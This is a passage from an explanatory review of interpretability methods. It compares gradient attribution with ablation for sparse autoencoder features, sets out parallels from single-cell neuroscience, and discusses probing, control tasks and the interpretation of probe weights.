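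The theorem still allows a direct test, which is to run the model on the changed input. Bilodeau and colleagues show that enough runs can settle whether the output is sensitive to an input, provided there is a limit on how steeply the output can change. In their example, a watermark covers ten pixels. If a 5% change in those pixels can move the output by more than 1%, about 20,000 runs would detect this over 90% of the time, with no false alarms. A narrower question can take far fewer runs. For Han and colleagues' "despair" feature, trying the pills without the frowning face takes one edited picture and one run. A heatmap can still be a good way to decide which edit to try.

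### Comparing attribution with ablation

Attribution is especially easy to test directly inside a model, because a researcher can remove a feature without blanking out any of the input. Researchers usually estimate how much each feature contributes to the output, then ablate the feature and compare the estimate with the actual change in the output. This tests attribution from features to the output, but the estimates rely on the same gradients as input heatmaps.

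Templeton and colleagues did this with Claude 3 Sonnet. One prompt asked for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. They measured the output as the difference between the model's scores for "Sacramento" and for "Albany" as the next word. For a feature with activation a and decoder direction d, the attribution is

a · (d · ∇L)

where L is the difference in scores and ∇L is its gradient with respect to the residual stream. One backward pass gives the attribution of every feature, whereas ablation takes a separate run for each.

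For the Bryant prompt, eight of the ten features with the highest attribution were also among the ten with the largest ablation effects, compared with only three of the ten most active features. A feature for California, which the model plausibly needs to get from Bryant to Sacramento, ranked only 97th by activation. Across the case studies, attribution and ablation had a correlation of 0.8. That is good enough for making a shortlist, which is how Templeton and colleagues often used attribution. They describe the Bryant prompt as "somewhat cherry-picked", and for some other prompts they found no interesting intermediate steps with this method.

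The gradient describes the effect of a small change, but removing a feature is often a large change. Suppose a feature has activation a = 3 and a later neuron computes ReLU(a − 2). The neuron's output is 1 and its slope is 1, so the attribution is 3 · 1 = 3. But ablating the feature lowers the output only from 1 to 0, because the ReLU outputs zero whenever a is below 2. Saturation causes the opposite error. In the earlier example of a function that levels off, the slope is zero on the flat part, so the attribution is zero, but ablation would still lower the output.

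Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, studied these errors in language models of up to 9 billion parameters. They replaced a component's activity with its activity on a slightly different prompt, rather than setting it to zero. They traced most of the error to how the rest of the network responds to the change. Curvature at the component itself was a poor guide to the error, and correcting for it made the estimates worse.

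Their correction adds the next term of the Taylor series. If δ is the change in the component's activity a, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the output L, the estimate becomes

∇L · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

For example, if the output is a² and a falls from 3 to 0, the gradient alone predicts a fall of 18. The extra term adds 9 back, which gives the correct fall of 9. A high ratio of the extra term to the first estimate, here 0.5, is also a sign that the first estimate is unreliable. Applying the correction in five smaller steps reduced the error by up to 82% in Llama 3.1 8B. Zhang and Wang did not test SAE features, and their mathematics assumes that the output changes smoothly, which is not true when features enter or leave the top k.

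Gradient estimates that correlate well with real interventions in one model may not do so in another. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared the two in two models that control robots. The correlation was 0.946 in GR00T N1.7 and 0.097 in π0.5, even after the researchers excluded one type of input change that had made the agreement worse. Good overall agreement can also hide large individual errors. In an image generator, *DifFRACT* (2026) found that connections with similar predicted strengths could differ tenfold or more in their actual effects.

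### Agreement between methods

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested SAE features more directly. They trained probes to classify film reviews as positive or negative from the activations of SAE features in GPT-2 Small. They used SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input to score how much each of 116 of these features contributed to a probe's decision. To measure each feature's effect on the language model, they raised the feature's activation at the last token and recorded the change in the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word.

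For a probe with a hidden layer, the three methods' rankings correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, but with the size of the measured effects at only 0.20 to 0.28. None of the methods reliably predicted whether a feature pushed towards "wonderful" or "awful". Checking one method against another would therefore have made someone far too confident in the rankings.

The experiment is weaker evidence against attribution than it seems, because the scores explain the probe, while the interventions measure the language model. If the probe relied on a feature that the model barely uses, a perfectly accurate explanation of the probe would fail this test. The choice between two words is also a crude measure of sentiment, since it moved in the expected direction only 70% to 77% of the time when the researchers edited sentences to make them more or less positive.

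Those edits also let Xie and Al-Moubayed partly check the attribution rankings, since they knew which features' activations had changed. After they added a positive or negative clause to a neutral sentence, a feature that had changed outranked one that hadn't about 79% of the time. After they deleted the only emotional word from a sentence, this happened 52% of the time, which is close to chance. An attribution method may therefore be much better at finding a feature that has appeared than one that has disappeared.

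### Small changes at the cutoff

TopK SAEs have the sharpest thresholds, and attribution graphs miss features that enter or leave the top k. Li also measured how the resulting error depends on the size of the change. At 512 positions in a text, Li changed the activation of each active feature in one layer of a small language model and compared the graph's prediction for the next layer with the actual change. As before, predicting no change gives an error of 1. The table shows the median error for a pair of TopK SAEs and a pair of ReLU SAEs on the same layers of the same model.

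| Type of SAE | Feature set to zero | Feature halved | Feature reduced by 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.794 | 0.781 | 0.018 |
| ReLU | 0.075 | 0.027 | 0.003 |

For a 10% reduction, few features cross the cutoff and both graphs are accurate. For an ablation, the ReLU graph remains fairly accurate, but the TopK graph is little better than predicting no change.

Choosing the top k again after the change fixes most of this, but it made predictions of the model's output worse. On a task where the model had to make a verb agree with its subject, the average error rose from 0.146 to 0.285, which is worse than the 0.237 from predicting no change. Li attributes this to the part of the model's activity that an SAE leaves unreconstructed. When one feature replaces another at the cutoff, the reconstruction changes by more than the model's real activity does. A change in the unreconstructed part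 cancels the excess, but the prediction leaves that part out. A graph can therefore show correctly which features will fire and still be misleading about what the model will do.

In this small model, estimating the effects of interventions was slower than computing them exactly. The corrected graph took 10.3 milliseconds to predict 48 interventions on a fast graphics processor, while rerunning the relevant part of the model took 2.93 milliseconds. The comparison could change with a larger model or more interventions.

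An attribution graph may also depend on the particular SAEs used to make it. Li trained several pairs of SAEs on the same model from different random starting weights. Since their features didn't match one to one, Li wrote each feature from one pair as a combination of a few features from another and used these combinations to translate the graphs. A translated graph captured 85% of the original (measured by squared connection strength) when the translation used all of the second pair's features, but only 47% when it used only the active ones. Adding back the tenth of the inactive features closest to the cutoff recovered 73% of the loss. A feature missing from a published graph may therefore have fallen just short of the top k in those SAEs and might well have appeared with another random start.

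## What has neuroscience learned from recording single cells and decoding populations?

Neuroscientists were interpreting single brain cells long before anyone trained an SAE, and they have argued for decades about how the evidence misleads. They look for the stimuli that make a cell fire most, map the parts of a stimulus that drive it, decode information from many cells at once, and silence cells to see what changes. Each method has a close counterpart in research on sparse features.

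| In neuroscience | For sparse features | Shared question |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred stimulus | Top-activating examples | What drives the unit most strongly? |
| Receptive field from reverse correlation | Attribution heatmap | Which parts of the input matter? |
| Population decoder | Probe | What information do many units carry together? |
| Inactivation | Ablation | What changes without the unit? |

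### Tuning curves and receptive fields

In the late 1950s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel were recording from single cells in the visual cortex of cats and getting little response to spots projected onto a screen. Then one cell fired vigorously as they pushed a glass slide into the projector. It was responding to the faint moving shadow of the slide's edge, but only when the edge was at a certain angle. Hubel and Wiesel went on to show that many cells in this area, now known as V1, respond to lines and edges at a particular orientation, which they could not have learned using spots alone.

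To measure such a response, a researcher varies the orientation in steps and plots the cell's average firing rate at each step. This plot, called a tuning curve, peaks at the cell's preferred orientation and includes the moderate and weak responses that a list of top examples leaves out. But as *Neural tuning and representational geometry* (2021) explains, a tuning curve describes the response to one particular property of the stimulus, which the researcher has to choose.

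V1 cells also respond to other properties, such as contrast. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (2024) reports that changing the contrast alters the height of a cell's orientation curve but generally not its width or the orientation at which it peaks. A faint line at the preferred orientation can therefore produce the same middling firing rate as a bold line at a somewhat different orientation. A weak activation of a sparse feature may be similarly ambiguous. Templeton and colleagues ran an informal version of a tuning experiment when they tested the code-error feature by changing the programming language or the type of mistake.

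Reverse correlation maps a cell's receptive field without requiring the researcher to choose a property. The animal sees a rapid series of random patterns, and the researcher averages the patterns that came just before each spike (a single firing of the cell). Places where light makes the cell fire appear light in the average, and places that don't matter appear grey. If the cell's firing rate is a weighted sum of the pixels, the average recovers the weights, apart from their overall scale. The result looks much like a heatmap, but it summarises many inputs, whereas a heatmap explains a single input.

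An average of the patterns before a spike can miss combinations, as heatmaps can. Suppose a cell fires whenever two neighbouring spots are both light or both dark. Half the patterns before a spike have two light spots and half have two dark ones, so the average is grey at both places, even though those two spots alone determine whether the cell fires. Complex cells in V1 pose a similar problem because they respond to stripes at a certain orientation almost regardless of where the light and dark stripes fall, so researchers have to analyse pairs of pixels to see what drives them.

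### The "Jennifer Aniston" cell

Cells further from the eye can respond to much more abstract things. Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, recorded from the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory, in eight patients with epilepsy. Doctors had implanted electrodes there to find the source of the patients' seizures. In a first session, the researchers showed about 94 pictures of celebrities, landmarks, animals and objects. In a later one, they showed three to eight different pictures of each subject that had made at least one unit respond. (A unit here is a single neuron or a few neurons that the electrode couldn't separate.)

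One unit responded to all seven pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston by herself, but weakly or not at all to the other 80 pictures, including some of her with Brad Pitt. A unit in another patient responded to inputs that share no simple visual pattern: photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her dressed as Catwoman, and her written name.

A third unit responded to the Sydney Opera House, to the words "Sydney Opera", and to the Baha'i Temple, which the patient had mistaken for the opera house. Its activity seems to have followed what the patient thought the building was. Someone labelling the unit from correctly captioned photographs would have missed this and might have called the unit polysemantic.

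Of 993 units, 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 of these responded consistently to different pictures of the same person or thing. A larger study, *Representation of abstract semantic knowledge in populations of human single neurons*, found a similar proportion of responsive units, 785 of 4,917, using 100 pictures. According to the review *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe*, researchers could use such cells to decode who was in a picture, but generally not which picture of that person the patient was seeing.

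Quian Quiroga and colleagues were careful not to claim that they had found a "grandmother cell", a hypothetical cell that responds to one person, such as Jennifer Aniston, and nothing else. Eight of the 51 units responded to two different people or things. The sessions lasted about half an hour and tested only a tiny part of what a patient might recognise. The researchers also reasoned that if each cell responded to only one subject, they would have been unlikely to find that subject so quickly.

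*How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* reports that the Aniston unit also responded to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in the television series *Friends*. The later sessions covered only about 14 people or objects on average, so they were not a strong test of whether a unit responds to anything besides Aniston. They were a much better test of whether it responds to many different pictures of her.

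### Pictures that nobody showed

The number of responsive cells is evidence about how cells would respond to pictures that nobody tested. Suppose a person recognises 10,000 things and each cell responds to exactly one of them. A typical session had 42 units and 88 pictures, so the expected number of responsive units would be 42 × 88/10,000, or about 0.37. The actual average was about 8. Grandmother cells could explain this only if the things pictured were about twenty times more likely than average to be the one thing a recorded cell responds to. It seems more likely that the responsive cells also respond to many things that weren't in the set.

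Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues, in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe* (2006), turned this reasoning into an estimate. Let a be the fraction of all stimuli to which a cell responds. Before seeing any data, they treat every value of a between 0 and 1 as equally likely. If the cell then responds to s of S pictures, Bayes' rule gives this probability density for a:

f(a) = (S + 1) · C(S, s) · aˢ · (1 − a)^(S − s)

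C(S, s) is the number of ways to choose s pictures from S. For a cell that responded to one picture out of 100, the density is highest at a = 1%, or 100 of the 10,000 things. Anything from about 0.2% to 5% remains plausible, so one cell's record is too little to estimate a precisely. Waydo and colleagues therefore extended the calculation to all the units in a session, including those that never responded.

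Based on recordings from 1,425 units, the best estimate was that a cell responds to 0.54% of objects. If an adult recognises between 10,000 and 30,000 objects, each cell would respond to roughly 50 to 150 of them. A typical picture would activate about 5 million of the region's roughly one billion neurons.

The exact numbers depend on strong assumptions. For example, the calculation assumes that all the cells share one value of a. At 0.54%, about 16 units should have responded in a typical session, twice as many as did, so the cells probably vary a good deal. Waydo and colleagues also treat 0.54% as an upper bound, because electrodes tend to miss silent cells and the patients saw many familiar people and places. If the cells represent only the few hundred things currently familiar to a patient, each might respond to just a few of them.

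Unresponsive cells are also hard to classify. *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* identified 86 "concept cells", which responded to exactly one picture and to its written name. According to the paper, any of the unresponsive units might have qualified if the patients had seen the right picture.

SAE researchers can search millions of tokens, so their data are much more likely to include the other subjects a feature responds to. Researchers who read only the top examples can still miss those subjects.

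### Reading a direction from many cells

In the motor cortex, which helps control movement, single cells are far less selective. *Vectorial principles of sensorimotor decoding* describes experiments by the neuroscientist Apostolos Georgopoulos and colleagues, in which a monkey moved a handle from the centre of a table to one of eight lights around it. About 75% of the cells active during the movement fired most for one preferred direction and gradually less for directions further away. One cell's firing rate is therefore a poor indicator of the movement's direction, since the same rate can occur on either side of the preferred direction.

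Georgopoulos's population vector combines the cells. Each cell contributes an arrow along its preferred direction, with a length equal to the change in its firing rate from a baseline. If the rate falls, the arrow points the opposite way. The sum of the arrows is the estimate:

P = Σᵢ (Rᵢ − bᵢ) · Cᵢ

Here Rᵢ is cell i's firing rate, bᵢ is its baseline and Cᵢ is an arrow of length one in its preferred direction. Suppose four cells have preferred directions of 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, and the monkey moves at 30°. If each rate changes by the cosine of the angle between the movement and the cell's preferred direction, the contributions are as follows.

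| Preferred direction | Change in rate | Horizontal part | Vertical part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 90° | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 180° | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 270° | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Sum | | 1.74 | 1 |

An arrow that goes 1.74 across and 1 up points to 30°. The most active cell alone would give 0°. The two cells whose rates fell contribute as much as the two whose rates rose, although the movement is far from their preferred directions.

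Without the 90° cell, the sum would be 1.74 across and 0.5 up, which points to 16°. With hundreds of cells, losing one would hardly change the estimate. A cell can therefore carry useful information even if silencing it has no visible effect.

Successful decoding also leaves open how the motor cortex works. *Neural Population Dynamics during Reaching Are Better Explained by a Dynamical System* favours an account in which the population's activity evolves over time according to its own rules, over one in which each cell represents some aspect of the movement. A researcher could decode the direction either way. (Probes raise the same issue in neural networks.)

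### Mixed selectivity and rotation

Many cells respond to combinations of things, which neuroscientists call mixed selectivity. Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013), in *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, studied it in the prefrontal cortex, where single cells respond to mixtures of several aspects of a task. Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, identify it with what AI researchers call polysemanticity.

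Cells that mix signals can be useful. Suppose an animal should respond when it sees a light or hears a tone, but not when it gets both. If one cell fires for the light and another for the tone, no weighted sum of the two with a single threshold can produce this response. Adding a third cell that fires only for the combination solves the problem, because light + tone − 2 × both equals 1 when exactly one is present and 0 otherwise. The decision depends on this third cell, though somebody looking for a cell with a simple label might dismiss it as confusing.

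Mixing can also be harmless to a decoder. Suppose one unit's activity x tracks the brightness of a picture and another's activity y tracks its size. Rotating this activity by 45° gives two new units:

u = (x + y)/√2

v = (y − x)/√2

Both new units respond to brightness and size, so both tuning curves have changed. But a linear decoder can still recover brightness as (u − v)/√2 and size as (u + v)/√2. The rotation also leaves the distances between pictures in this space unchanged. A population can therefore contain the same information whether its individual units are easy to label or respond to a mix of properties.

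*From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) describes a comparison between standard word vectors, which represent words as lists of numbers, and sparse ones in which no number can be negative. The two were about equally good at predicting brain scans and human behaviour. But in a test of whether people could make sense of the individual dimensions, precision was 46% for the standard vectors and 92% for the sparse ones. Although the two sets aren't exact rotations of each other, the comparison shows how little a population's predictive power reveals about its individual units.

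Real firing rates can't be negative either, which limits how far one can rotate them. If x and y are each sometimes active alone, the activity includes the points (1, 0) and (0, 1), and any rotation that mixes the units makes one of the firing rates negative. But if the only points are (2, 1) and (1, 2), a rotation of 10° keeps everything positive and changes both tuning curves.

Dorrell, Latham and Whittington (2026), in *Convex Efficient Coding*, proved a general version of this. If a population represents its information with as little energy as possible, and its tuning curves are different enough from one another, every equally efficient population has the same tuning curves, only assigned to different neurons. This partly justifies studying single cells. Zhou and Klindt proved a related result, in which each neuron represents exactly one underlying variable, but it requires exactly as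 many neurons as variables and particular assumptions about how the data arise. Neither result covers the residual stream of a transformer, whose coordinates can be negative.

Even a complete record of a population's activity doesn't show what each neuron responds to. *Reading a neuron's tuning from its correlations with other neurons* (2026) explains that methods using population activity alone can recover tuning only up to symmetries. If cells with similar preferred orientations are active together, a researcher can arrange them in a ring. But turning the whole ring by 20° fits the activity just as well, so the researcher has to show the animal a line at a known angle to find out which orientation each cell prefers.

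### Silencing an area that tracks decisions

A brain area can closely track a decision without being needed for it. *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream* (Katz, Yates and colleagues, 2016) compared two areas in monkeys that watched a moving pattern for about a second, then reported its direction by looking at one of two targets. Cells in the middle temporal area (MT) responded to the motion. Activity in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP) gradually rose or fell at a rate that depended on the strength of the motion, as expected if LIP were adding up the evidence.

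The researchers measured how well each cell's activity tracked the monkey's choices when the stimulus stayed the same. Given two such trials that ended in different choices, a cell's choice probability is the chance that it fired more on the trial with the choice its firing usually accompanies, so 0.5 means no relation. The average was 0.54 in MT and 0.70 in LIP. From these numbers, LIP seems much more important to the decision than MT.

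They then injected muscimol, a drug that temporarily silences neurons. Silencing MT reduced the monkeys' sensitivity to the direction of motion by 68.5%. Silencing LIP reduced it by 3.7%, which was not statistically significant across 21 sessions. The drug was evidently working, because silencing LIP made the monkeys choose targets on the affected side less often in a task where they could freely choose either of two targets.

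Other areas may have taken over when LIP was silenced, or they may always do the same work, which would make LIP unnecessary. Katz and colleagues looked for signs of compensation within and between sessions and found none. They also put both targets on the affected side, to reduce any help from LIP in the other hemisphere, and still saw no clear effect. They accepted that redundancy remained possible.

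The main reply came from Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022), in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*. They silenced about 1.5 times as much tissue and tracked four monkeys' choices trial by trial. In the first 100 trials, all four chose the target on the affected side less often. In most sessions, this bias faded over a few hundred trials and had almost disappeared by 500, although the neurons remained silent. Averaging over a whole session could easily hide such an effect. The bias was also weaker in later sessions in the three monkeys that received muscimol.

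Jeurissen and colleagues conclude that a negative result from inactivation doesn't rule out a causal role. That seems right, but their results don't fully restore the earlier view of LIP. The effect was mostly a bias towards one side, with no consistent loss of sensitivity, and they compare it to a change in the prior probability or value of an option. Such an effect doesn't establish that LIP adds up the evidence. They also suggest that the conspicuous moving elements in Katz and colleagues' display gave the monkeys less reason to accumulate evidence over time, so the two experiments may have tested slightly different abilities.

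Compensation can also occur in MT. Fetsch, Odean and colleagues (2018), in *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination*, used light to suppress a small part of MT and found that the resulting bias was only temporary. Positive results also need careful interpretation, because silencing one area can disrupt others that depend on it. A more recent study, *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex*, combines the two kinds of measurement by comparing choice probability before and after inactivation to separate the causal part of the signal from the rest.

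A trained network's weights stay fixed during an ablation, so it can't learn to compensate over hundreds of trials. But a network can have redundancy, just as a brain can.

### Testing the methods on a microprocessor

Neuroscientists often hope that recording more cells will resolve such disputes. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested that hope on the processor from an early Atari games console, using a simulation that gives the state of all 3,510 transistors and the voltage on every wire. Engineers already know how this chip works, so Jonas and Kording could check whether neuroscience methods explained it correctly.

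They first removed one transistor at a time and checked whether the chip could still start each of three games. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Some transistors were necessary for only one game. These perform simple operations, such as part of an addition, that one game happened to need and the others didn't, so it would be a mistake to call one of them a "Donkey Kong transistor".

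Next they plotted tuning curves. How often a few transistors switched on depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel displayed, although none of the examples they show has a direct role in setting that brightness. The tuning probably reflected differences between stages of the game.

They also reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns and compared these with 25 known signals inside the chip. Some patterns closely matched the clock signal that synchronizes the chip and the signal for reading or writing memory. Both signals are real and important, but finding them didn't reveal how the chip processes information.

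The failure is partly due to the experiment. The simulation covered only the start of each game, and each game uses many functions at once. Jonas and Kording acknowledge that removing transistors would have been more informative if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation. They call their use of the methods naive and warn against generalising from processors to brains. A neuroscientist who could choose the chip's inputs would surely have learned more. Still, Jonas and Kording had complete data and could intervene on any part, and this was not enough without a good hypothesis about what the parts do together.

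AI researchers have the same kind of access but much more of it, and this is where their situation differs most from that of neuroscientists. Quian Quiroga and colleagues recorded about 47 units at a time, wherever the patients' treatment required electrodes, and had half an hour to show their pictures. Katz and colleagues had to compare a monkey's performance on different occasions. In an artificial network, a researcher can record every unit on any number of inputs and read every weight. The researcher can also run the same input twice, changing only one unit, so that any difference in the output comes from that change. Neuroscientists can only debate whether the Aniston unit would also respond to pictures of something else, or whether another area takes over from LIP, but AI researchers can check many objections like those directly.

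## If a concept can be decoded from the features, does the model use it?

In the monkey experiments, activity in one brain area tracked decisions closely, yet silencing that area had little lasting effect on the decisions. Similarly, a researcher may be able to decode a concept from a neural network's activity even though the network doesn't use it.

### Training a probe

To train a probe for legal text, a researcher collects passages that people have labelled as legal or not, runs the model on each one and saves its activity x at one layer, often at the last token. The most common probe, logistic regression, computes

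p = σ(w · x + b)

The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, so p is an estimate of the probability that the passage is legal. Training adjusts the weights w and the bias b to fit the labels, while the model stays fixed. The researcher then tests the probe on new passages. A common score is the AUC, the chance that the probe ranks a random legal passage above a random non-legal one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

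A probe can also take SAE features as input instead of the raw activity. With one feature, the probe is little more than a threshold on that feature's activation. Sparse probing uses a few features. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues compare each feature's average activation on the two classes, keep the k features with the largest differences and train the probe on those.

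If the probe does well on new passages, the activity contains information about the label in a form this kind of probe can read. If it does badly, the information may still be there in another form. For example, a linear probe would fail on a concept that is present when exactly one of two features is active.

A good score can also reflect a quirk of the dataset. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that distinguished ChatGPT's writing from human writing with an AUC of 0.82, but it fired mainly on punctuation, and the AI texts more often ended in a full stop while the human texts more often ended in a space. Another feature identified sentences containing "living room" with an AUC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, its AUC fell to 0.64 because it doesn't fire on the French phrase.

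### Control tasks

A powerful probe might also learn the task itself and rely very little on the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech, out of 45 tags, from its vector in ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they assigned each word a random tag, the same for every occurrence, and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. Random tags follow no linguistic rule, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

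| Probe | Part of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes are equally good at the real task, but the large one could have achieved most of its accuracy by memorising words. Selectivity can also change a conclusion about the model. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4). Both differences may arise only because it is easier to tell from the first layer which word is present.

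*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agreed that probes need baselines but objected to the random-tag control task, because it always gives a word like "love" the same tag, even though the word can be a noun or a verb in real text. The task therefore rewards pure memorisation and hardly resembles language. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that had looked highly selective in other tests scored 74.48% on random tags, which made it look like the least selective. The paper questions the assumption that success on random tags is due to the probe alone, since a model's vectors also help if they make each word easy to identify.

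Researchers still use control tasks, but now often design them to test for a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning would work when transplanted. States from earlier in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could have done well from position alone. The control shuffled the labels among states at the same position, and all 50 probes in the main analysis did better than their controls.

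### Do SAE features make better probes?

If SAE features match the concepts a model has, a probe that reads a few of them might need less data and cope better with unfamiliar text. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 datasets of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a headline made the front page or whether a tweet expresses happiness. They used the language model Gemma 2 9B and SAEs with roughly 16,000 to a million features. They compared the SAE probes with logistic regression and four other standard methods, all applied to the model's raw activations.

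Trying more methods makes it more likely that one will win by chance, so the researchers simulated someone who chooses a method for each dataset using validation data and only then sees the test score. With plenty of training data, this person chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score was slightly lower than when SAE probes weren't an option. SAE probes gave no average benefit when training examples were scarce, when one class was rare or when some labels were wrong. When the test text differed from the training text, SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression.

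SAE probes looked less promising when compared with better baselines. They beat ordinary probes on 2.2% of datasets when both used only the last token. Using each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text raised this to 19.6%, but the ordinary probes still used only the last token. When the ordinary probes could combine tokens too, the SAE probes' share fell to 8.7%.

Other studies have reported better results for SAE probes. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, points out that these results don't necessarily contradict those of Kantamneni and colleagues, because the studies use different features, classifiers, baselines and ways of combining tokens.

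Newer SAEs have not changed these results much. The design in *Shaped SAEs* (2026) beat earlier SAEs on a standard benchmark but improved only marginally on the 113 datasets. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) used artificial activity built from known features. Ordinary probes detected those features with an average F1 score of 0.974, compared with about 0.88 for the best SAE. (F1 is high only when a detector has both high sensitivity and high precision, the share of its positive results that are correct.) Badly chosen concepts can't explain this gap, because the features were known in advance. Sparse probing may also reveal little about an SAE's training, since partly random dictionaries scored within three percentage points of a fully trained one in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026).

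These results are a good reason to try an ordinary probe before choosing an SAE probe as a detector. They are weaker evidence about whether the features are real, because an ordinary probe can use the part of the activity that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Kantamneni and colleagues also acknowledge that even a model's true features might give a probe only a mild advantage.

### A large weight on a channel with no signal

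It is tempting to read a probe's weights as a list of the features that encode the concept. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, explained why this fails, using brain recordings. Suppose channel 1 records a signal s plus some noise d, and channel 2 records only the same noise:

x₁ = s + d

x₂ = d

Subtracting channel 2 from channel 1 recovers the signal exactly, because x₁ − x₂ = s. The best decoder therefore has weights (1, −1). The two weights are equally large even though channel 2 contains no signal, because channel 2 is used to cancel the noise in channel 1.

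To find out where the signal is, Haufe and colleagues multiply the weights by the data's covariance matrix, which has each channel's variance on its diagonal and the covariance between channels elsewhere. If s and d are independent, with variances of 1 and 9, channel 1 has a variance of 10, channel 2 has a variance of 9, and their covariance is 9. The multiplication gives

(10 · 1 + 9 · (−1), 9 · 1 + 9 · (−1)) = (1, 0)

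This result, called the activation pattern, correctly assigns the signal to channel 1 alone. Other variances would change the size of the first number, but the second would still be 0.

The same thing could happen with SAE features. Suppose one feature fires on legal text and on numbered lists, while another fires only on numbered lists, which are equally common in legal and other text. A probe for legal text would give the second feature a large negative weight to cancel out the first feature's response to lists. A large probe weight therefore doesn't show that a feature encodes the concept.

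A zero weight doesn't show that a unit lacks the concept, either. If we add a third channel containing s, d and its own noise, the best decoder assigns it zero weight because the first two channels already give a perfect answer, but the activation pattern is now (1, 0, 1).

In simulations with 64 channels, Haufe and colleagues found that the weights of three logistic-regression decoders correlated with the true pattern at only 0.44 to 0.76. The conversion raised the correlations to between 0.96 and 0.99. Forcing most of the weights to zero doesn't solve the problem, because the decoder can still extract a signal that is spread over many channels. Likewise, a sparse probe that uses four features could be detecting a concept that forty features carry.

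The activation pattern includes any unit that responds to something correlated with the concept. It describes only how the signal appears in the data, not whether the model uses that signal.

### Removing the information

In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues tested whether BERT uses a piece of information by removing it and checking whether BERT got worse at predicting words. They studied six grammatical or semantic properties in BERT's final layer. For each property, they trained a linear probe on BERT's vectors and removed the directions it used. For a single direction w of length one, this replaces a vector h with h − (w · h)w. They then trained another probe on what was left, and repeated the removal until no linear probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. They had BERT predict words from the altered vectors and, as a control, from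 vectors with the same number of random directions removed.

BERT's accuracy was about 94% before any removal. The table shows five of the properties.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
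| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |

The probes could find phrase boundaries fairly well, but removing that information did not hurt BERT's predictions. Across all six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how important the information was to those predictions. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers. In this test, BERT's input also included the word it was predicting. When they hid the word, as in BERT's training, removing information about where phrases start lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, and removing information about where they end lowered it by 1.5 points.

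The bottom row is harder to interpret, because removing 738 directions from a vector of 768 numbers destroys much more than grammar. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment on three properties. With the original removal method, removing random directions did more damage than removing the chosen ones for two of the three properties, so the test gave no evidence that BERT used those two.

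They then tried mean projection. For each label, this removes the direction from the average of all other examples to the average of the examples with that label. Removing the 41 directions for grammatical relations lowered word accuracy to 79.5%, while removing 41 random directions left it at 94.0%. With LEACE, a method that provably removes all linear information about a property, accuracy fell to 86.8%. So BERT does seem to use grammatical relations, but the original method greatly exaggerated how much depends on them. Even a precise method can remove information that only correlates with the property, such as a word's position in the sentence.

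### Ablating the units that a decoder would choose

A unit that fires for only one class of image is a good decoder all by itself, so one might expect the network to depend on it more than on other units. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, checked this in three image classifiers. They measured each unit's class selectivity as

(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

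where μ_max is the unit's average activation on its preferred class and μ_rest is its average on all the others. A unit that averages 8 on cats and 2 on everything else scores 0.6. They then ablated units one at a time and measured how much the network's performance suffered.

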